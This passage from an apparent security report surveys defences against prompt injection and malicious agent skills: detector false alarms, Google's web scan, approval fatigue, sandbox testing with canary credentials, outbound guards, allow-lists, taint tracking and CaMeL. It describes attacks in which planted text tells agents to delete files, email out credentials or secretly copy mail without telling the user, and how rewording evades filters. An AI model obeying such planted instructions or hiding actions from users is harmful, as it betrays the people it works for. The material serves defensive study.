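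### Using an instruction and mentioning it

Many false alarms come from harmless texts about attacks. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A "Keep out" sign on a door uses the words to give an order, while a book about signs that quotes them only mentions them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, which may have to classify, translate, report or carry out the same words, depending on the context.

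Security articles and training courses often mention attacks, and legitimate security tools can look just as suspicious, as SkillsMetric's highest scores showed. Shire and Kim tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics. A simple list of keywords and patterns raised no false alarms in their ordinary test, where it caught only 3.5 percent of attacks, but it flagged 22.9 percent of the security prompts. The guard with the F1 above 0.98 flagged 31.4 percent of the security prompts from public collections. A simpler trained detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help making a legal research tool resistant to hijacking.

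Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because the guard gave many harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, 32.1 percent of the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9. Shire and Kim then retrained the guard with 419 additional harmless examples. False alarms fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent on prompts that the researchers had written themselves, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent on prompts from public collections. The guard had probably learned to recognise the style of the new examples rather than the difference between carrying out an attack and mentioning one.

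People can usually tell from context whether a match functions as an instruction to a model or only quotes, describes or explains one. In the study by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, reviewers decided this by examining the surrounding text and the match's place on the page, such as inside a block of sample code.

Unit 42's article is a harder case because it both mentions and uses instructions to AI agents. It quotes attacks to explain them, but its opening notice is itself an instruction to AI agents to treat those attacks as educational. A detector that looks for instructions to an AI would correctly flag the notice, but the notice does not make the page an attack. An agent summarising the article can report the notice to the user as the publisher's advice. It should not treat the notice as an order or as proof that the page is safe, since anyone can write one.

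A quoted attack can still be dangerous if the agent's model follows it as an instruction. When a page seems to contain an injection, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a warning to the model's input but still lets the model read the page. A false alarm then adds only a few words to the input, and the user still gets the summary.

### Google's scan of Common Crawl

Google met the same difficulty in the scan it published in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which contain 2 to 3 billion pages each, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web. In early experiments, most matches were harmless text in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Google therefore narrowed the results in three stages:

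1. A pattern search found pages with well-known injection phrases.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, classified the intent of the suspicious text and judged whether it belonged to the surrounding document or was out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

Filtering in stages helps when attacks are rare because each stage raises the share of attacks among the remaining documents. In the million-document example, a second detector with the same recall and false positive rate could check the 10,089 flagged documents. It would keep 81 attacks and about 100 false alarms, raising precision from 0.9 percent to 45 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a security article that triggers a false alarm in one detector is likely to trigger one in another.

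Most of the planted instructions that Google found were harmless or self-serving, such as pranks and promotions. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google also found several sites that tried to make an agent delete the user's files, and a few attempts to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some of the data-theft attempts told an AI to collect IP addresses and credentials and email them to a given address. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

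Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, which it interpreted as growing interest in such attacks. But it published no counts, so readers can't calculate a base rate or tell whether the increase was a few dozen pages or many thousands. The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. Help Net Security reported that neither company had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several sites pointed to organised tooling.

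The scan could not find instructions with uncommon wording, because Gemini and the human reviewers saw only pages that the patterns had matched. Common Crawl also skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. The scan did not cover private emails or documents. Google's results are therefore good evidence that few injections with common wording on the open web were meant to steal data, but they provide little evidence about attacks written for a particular victim.

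### Setting the threshold

A detector with low precision can still be worth running if false alarms are cheap and missed attacks are expensive. Let *M* be the loss from a missed attack and *A* the cost of a false alarm. If a document has probability *p* of containing an attack, letting it through costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*A*. The detector should flag the document when

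*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Suppose each missed attack costs $10,000. In the example with a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector could prevent $900,000 of losses while raising 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth running if a false alarm costs less than about $90. A minute of a reviewer's time costs far less than that, but halting an important job may cost more. Owners should tolerate fewer false alarms if their agent resists planted instructions, because a missed attack does harm only if the agent obeys it. If the agent obeys 2 percent of planted instructions, the average loss per missed attack falls to $200, and the detector is worth running only if a false alarm costs less than about $1.80.

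A detector's score cannot be used directly as *p*. Suppose a guard is trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, and a score of 0.9 correctly means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an attack for that mix. Among the million documents, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability below 0.1 percent. A default threshold of 0.5 therefore does not indicate the right setting for actual use.

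Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At auto mode's 0.4 percent false positive rate, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if every block ended the session, but the agent usually needs only one retry.

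The threshold can also vary with the action. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that more false alarms may be acceptable for a phone call to confirm a large transfer than for a block on routine calls. Checking only high-value decisions can improve precision, because attacks may make up a larger share of them.

### What frequent warnings do to people

These calculations assume that reviewers judge every flag correctly, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce.

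The effect also appears with email. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which malicious messages made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the mail. Participants detected them less accurately at 1 percent, about the share of real attacks among the 10,089 flags in the example.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about people who supervise agents. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the actions are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If a detector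 flagged 90 of 100 attacks and reviewers rejected them at the testers' rate, the reviewers would stop about 12.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so they may make up more of the later group. The testers weren't risking their own files, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a result that favours its product.

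People also turn the warnings off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the command's effects clear. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

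*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Staff who maintain detectors often respond to such false alarms by adding permanent exceptions to their rules, and any attack that fits an exception will then pass unnoticed.

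Fewer prompts alone may not make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action. Another set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with standing rules. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

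The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap does not measure attention to security alone. Still, a prompt that names the file an agent wants to send and its destination address gives the user something specific to judge, which a raw command often does not.

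## Checking what the agent does instead of what the text says

A program can check the same two details, the file and its destination, before an agent sends anything. An attacker can word a request in many ways, but stolen data has to reach a place the attacker can read, and a hidden payload has to run. When Rahman and Kim reworded their attacks, the models' compliance varied enormously, but every successful attack still put the secret in an outgoing message or a reply.

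Checking actions is also hard, because agents routinely send data and run programs for good reasons. Before anyone installs a skill, defenders can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no real damage, and observe what it does. They can also restrict a working agent's actions as it requests them.

### Running skills with fake credentials

In a study first released in February 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from two community registries for malicious ones. They narrowed the collection in three stages:

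1. Pattern matching looked for 14 kinds of suspicious behaviour, such as collecting access keys or downloading a script and running it. GPT-5.2 also read the written instructions, because attackers can phrase those too freely for fixed patterns.
2. Each remaining skill ran in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, for at most 60 seconds. Monitors recorded network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system. A skill advanced if it did something suspicious, such as sending out a fake key, contacting an undocumented address or running code it had decoded.
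3. Two researchers read the logs and the code, and compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated malice as at least probable.

| Skills remaining after | Number | Share eventually confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Pattern matching and GPT-5.2 | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Sandbox runs | 762 | 20.6% |
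| Manual review | 157 | 100% |

Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers rejected were harmless tools with security functions, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The registries later removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious, 85 of which came from one publisher using a template.

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6 percent for their whole process and at most 1.1 percent for Cisco's scanner, which reads skills without running them. These figures are not comparable because Cisco's comes from the full collection, where confirmed attacks were very rare, while the 99.6 percent comes from a set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. That set was also easy to classify, because the malicious skills were ones the process had already confirmed and the harmless ones had matched none of its patterns. The 99.6 percent also conflicts with the reported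 0.6 false alarms per batch of 60, which would put precision at about 98 percent at most.

The table gives a fairer comparison. Of the skills that the first stage flagged, 3.7 percent were malicious. The share was more than five times as high among the skills that the sandbox flagged, but people still had to reject about four of every five of them.

A 60-second run can miss a lot. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 93.2 percent of this sample contained triggers the run had not set off, such as a certain date, a production server or administrator rights. Another 1.9 percent were attacks that stored something in one session and used it in a later one. The remaining 4.9 percent were legitimate security tools.

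If the sample is representative, about 3,850 candidates contained dormant triggers, roughly 25 times the number of confirmed skills. An appendix to the paper calls them all dormant malware, but nobody saw them do harm, and legitimate programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. The number of malicious candidates could therefore range from a couple of hundred to about 4,000. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern may also include malicious ones, since the researchers did not test those in the sandbox.

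Monitoring what a skill's code does is also not enough when the skill does harm through its written instructions. SKILL.md files, which hold these instructions, contained 84.2 percent of the harmful elements the researchers labelled. One skill told agents to copy every email to the attacker and not to mention it. An observer would see the copying only if an agent followed the instructions and wrote an email during the test.

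### Supplying the missing trigger

A longer time limit helps only if the trigger eventually occurs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the trigger themselves in *SkillSentry*. Their program infers what a skill should need to do from its description, then searches the skill's files for behaviour that might go beyond that. For each suspected behaviour, it creates two simulated environments, one with only what the task requires and another that adds a decoy, such as a fake password file.

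The program runs the same task in both environments, with and without the skill. If an action also happens without the skill, the program ignores it, because the task or the agent must have caused it. It reports a violation only if the skill completed an action that its advertised purpose does not require. If it cannot trigger the suspected behaviour, it reports the case as unresolved.

Test runs without guidance from the skill's files caught only 2 to 8 percent of harmful skills in three collections, compared with 95 to 99.5 percent for the full program. Judging by the rounded percentages, the unguided test seems to have used as few as 25 harmful skills from some collections, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

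Running the skills helped most when attackers had rewritten them. On *MalSkillBench*, Skill Vetter, which asks a language model to read the whole skill, caught 98.7 percent of malicious skills, and SkillSentry caught 94.7 percent. On four collections of skills rewritten to hide the same harmful behaviour, Skill Vetter caught between 0 and 22 percent, while SkillSentry caught between 76 and 100 percent. Reading could still work on rewritten skills, as Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 98 percent in one of these collections, but it caught only 28 percent in another.

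Li and colleagues used a language model to simulate the environments, so a skill might behave differently on a real computer. Their method was also slower than the other scanners in one test, taking about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with 2 to 51 seconds for the others. That is practical for a marketplace checking a new skill, but too slow for an agent to run on every web page.

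*The Devil Wears Markdown* tests more directly how much a sandbox record adds. The same group of language models judged 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills four times, with different evidence each time.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
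| Files, rule matches and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the sandbox record helped the models catch nine more malicious skills and cut false alarms from 21 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox, with orders to skip dangerous steps and record why. Its notes then went to different models, which made the final judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Claude's opinion of each skill rather than from what the skill did, and the experiment can't show how much.

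### What a canary can prove

The fake credentials in these tests are called canaries. No legitimate task needs one, so a canary in an outgoing message is close to proof of a leak. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a test system that creates new canaries for every run, so that investigators can trace a leak to a specific skill and run. The system determines the result by applying fixed rules to recorded events, such as a canary appearing in a web request, and does not use the agent's account of what it did.

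A canary that stays in place proves much less than one that is taken. The agent may have refused the instruction, or the right conditions may never have arisen, so *From Instructions to Exploits* does not count a failure to reproduce an attack as evidence that a skill is harmless. A thief who wants a customer list may also ignore a fake password.

### Searching outgoing data for known secrets

The simplest control on a deployed agent is an outbound guard. The harness keeps a list of secrets, such as access keys, and searches each outgoing message for them. If a message would send a secret anywhere other than its approved server, the harness blocks the message. The harness can also remove secrets from the agent's replies.

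This guard is fast, works with any model and doesn't depend on the wording of the attacker's request. However, it protects only secrets that someone has listed, so it suits access keys better than business plans. It can also miss a secret if the agent changes the secret's form before sending it.

Rahman and Kim tested this weakness with a fake secret. A guard that searched for the exact text missed the secret when the model sent it in a different form. They then built a guard that could convert several of these forms back to the original text. It stopped every leak in those forms but missed every leak in one form they had left out. *LLM Censorship* had predicted this problem for any filter that tries to recognise meaning in a model's output.

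The tests provide little evidence about false alarms, because the fake secret was an artificial string that would never occur in ordinary writing. A guard protecting a passphrase made of common words would sometimes block harmless messages.

### Restricting destinations

An allow-list avoids the recognition problem because the harness checks only where the data is going. If the address is not on the list, the harness blocks the message, whatever it contains. It also blocks addresses that resemble trusted ones, provided it compares the whole server name. Such addresses fooled models in Rahman and Kim's experiment.

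The researchers report that 0 percent of attacks succeeded against an allow-list. They acknowledge that this follows from the design, since their planted pages tried to send the secret to servers not on the list. The result is a reason to use allow-lists where they fit, but it does not show how well one would work in a real company.

An allow-list also blocks legitimate messages to new addresses. An agent that files expense reports may need only two destinations, while a research assistant may need thousands that nobody can list in advance. Rahman and Kim did not measure how many real jobs need few enough destinations for an allow-list to be practical.

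### Following data from its source

For agents that must be able to contact new addresses, Rahman and Kim recommend taint tracking, though they did not test it. The system marks each value and everything derived from it, as in GuardDog's rule for code, and blocks marked data from going to forbidden destinations. Changing the secret's form does not help the attacker, because the system does not need to recognise the secret.

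*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea of marking data to research on information flow from the 1970s. A confidentiality mark records who may receive the data, which can stop a private file from being sent out. An integrity mark records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, which can stop a stranger's email from determining who receives a payment.

Marks are easy to follow through an ordinary program because each instruction specifies which values it uses. In a language model, any word of the output may depend on any word of the input. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that traditional taint tracking fails for this reason. A cautious system can mark everything the model writes after reading a secret. This is safe, but an agent that has opened a private file may then be unable to send even a harmless message to a new address.

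Cai and Wen's alternative, NeuroTaint, tries to identify which data influenced an action. It looks for copied and reworded content, effects on the agent's decisions, and data that returns from memory in a later session. In a benchmark of 400 scenarios, Cai and Wen found that it detected data flows from source to destination much better than Fides, an earlier system that attaches labels to an agent's data. But deciding what influenced a model requires judgement, and a mistake can let a secret out, so NeuroTaint loses some of the certainty that makes taint tracking attractive.

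*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines cautious marking with a judge. Taint tracking lists every private record that might have influenced a message, and the judge compares the message with those records. The judge can then detect a paraphrase or partial copy that would look harmless without the records.

A defense can also test by experiment whether untrusted text influenced the agent. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent after a tool returns text and reruns its next step several times without carrying out any action. In some of the reruns, it first removes instructions from the untrusted text. If the agent then no longer plans the same action, the text probably caused it, and the agent continues with the cleaned version.

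No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in tests on AgentDojo with three models and three families of attack. The agents completed 76.1 percent of their users' tasks while under attack, and the false positive rate on harmless tasks was between 2.06 and 5.15 percent. AgentSentry requires several additional model runs at each point it checks.

### Separating the reader from the planner

An attacker gains much less from a planted instruction if the model that reads it can't use tools and doesn't hold any secrets. Willison proposed such a separation in 2023, and Google DeepMind researchers extended it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

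1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a tag recording that it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the address is not one the user trusts, it can ask the user for approval.

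A planted instruction in the email can change the address that the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads the email (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the planted text also couldn't change the message's subject or body, and the recipient's address stayed marked as untrusted.

The tag repairs a flaw in Willison's original design, which separated the two models but did not track where values came from. An attacker could have supplied a false address for Bob, and the assistant would have sent Bob's message there. The false address for the accountant in the earlier tax-return example would have worked the same way.

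Rahman and Kim tested a simplified version in which the planner never saw the web page and the reader never held the secret. No trial counted as a leak, although the paper mentions one slip by the planner in 100 trials. As with the allow-list, the result follows mainly from the design, since the reader can't reveal a secret it doesn't have.

On the same model, two weaker forms of separation were less effective than keeping the secret away from whatever read the untrusted text. When the researchers put the page in a channel reserved for untrusted text, the reworded attacks still succeeded in 38.8 percent of trials. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injected instructions, leaked the secret in 32.5 percent. It had resisted a standard injection in all 20 control trials, so the researchers had probably set it up correctly.

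The planner and reader preserved 90 percent of the agent's usefulness, but that figure is based on only 10 summaries, 9 of them satisfactory, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 percent. Each task also had only one step, which the planner could choose without knowing what the page contained. Rahman and Kim expect a larger loss of usefulness when the right action depends on what the agent reads.

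The full CaMeL system has done well in tests with longer tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. But it was significantly slower than lightweight defences in tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the planner has to write a whole program.

It also requires someone to write security policies and keep them current. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, because he has found such rules difficult even after two decades of work on software security. When the policies do not settle a case, the user has to approve the action, and frequent prompts can lead people to approve everything. In companies with several agents, an instruction planted in a database can also pass from one agent to another, and a tag protects the second agent only if it stays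 attached to the data.

### Keeping only the data a task needs

Tool-result parsing uses fewer resources to limit what reaches the agent. An agent that needs an email address may receive an entire contact record, including a comments field in which a stranger could have written anything. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), a model first specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. It then extracts only those items from the tool's output, and the agent never receives the rest.

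Some tasks need a long passage, such as the body of an email to summarise. For these, Yu and colleagues add a second check, in which the system shows the passage to a model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system removes the words that prompted the call.

Using both steps reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from between 22 and 30 percent, depending on the model, to at most 0.53 percent. But the agents also completed far fewer tasks when there was no attack. Qwen3-32b completed 83.5 percent of its tasks without the defence and at most 45.4 percent with it. For the other two models, the number of completed tasks fell by between a fifth and almost half. The extra processing gave the models more chances to make mistakes, including removing information the task required.

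The three attacks in the test used well-known wording, so attacks written for this defence might succeed more often. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that parsing can't stop false data in the correct format, such as an attacker's email address presented as a doctor's. CaMeL's tag would at least record that the address came from an untrusted source.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Many useful tasks conflict with these restrictions. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the latest email requests, no planner can write the steps until something has read the email. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that restrictive designs need a clear specification of the agent's intended actions. The researchers quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* acknowledge that their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary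 tasks.

*AgentDyn* (2026) provides some evidence that defences can make agents less useful. GPT-4o, under attack and without any defence, completed about half its tasks both on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work. Most of the five defences tested kept task completion above 50 percent on AgentDojo, but every defence used with GPT-4o caused a sharp drop on AgentDyn. Those defences stopped most attacks partly by obstructing legitimate work.

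A company can reduce the conflict by giving different jobs to different agents. An agent that browses freely needs no access to private files, and an agent that handles payroll may never need to contact a new address. Some jobs require both private files and new addresses, such as researching a new supplier and sending it a confidential specification. For those jobs, the user can approve the destination, but this works only if the user checks it.

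### Approved services that pass data on

An allow-list can include a legitimate service that an attacker also uses. The skill that copied every email to an attacker could rely on the user's own mail service to deliver the copies, so it did not need to contact a suspicious server. Liu and colleagues also found a skill for Lark, a collaboration service, that included credentials connecting its users to the attacker's workspace. A list that approved these services by server name would not have blocked either skill.

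The harness therefore has to check the recipient or account as well as the server. It must examine every recipient of an email, including blind-copied ones, and check who owns a shared workspace. The harness can enforce these rules only where it can read the details of the request, and services change what their features can do. EchoLeak's discoverers, for instance, got past a policy that limited which servers a browser could contact.

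### Damage that sends nothing out

Controls on outgoing data can't prevent damage inside the user's computer. Li and colleagues describe a skill called oura-briefing, whose documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter read this and classified the skill as normal. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the skill without giving confirmation. The skill deleted files anyway, while the decoys remained untouched in the run without the skill.

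Another skill, Mission Control, was described as a read-only dashboard, but its setup program made a shared folder writable by every user of the computer. Skill Vetter classified this skill as normal too. Neither action required sending data to anyone, so an outbound guard or an allow-list would have had nothing to block.

A harness can apply policies to deletions and permission changes just as it can to messages, but only if those actions pass through it. Once an agent starts a script, the script can change files without another tool call, so the operating system or sandbox has to restrict it to the files its task requires.
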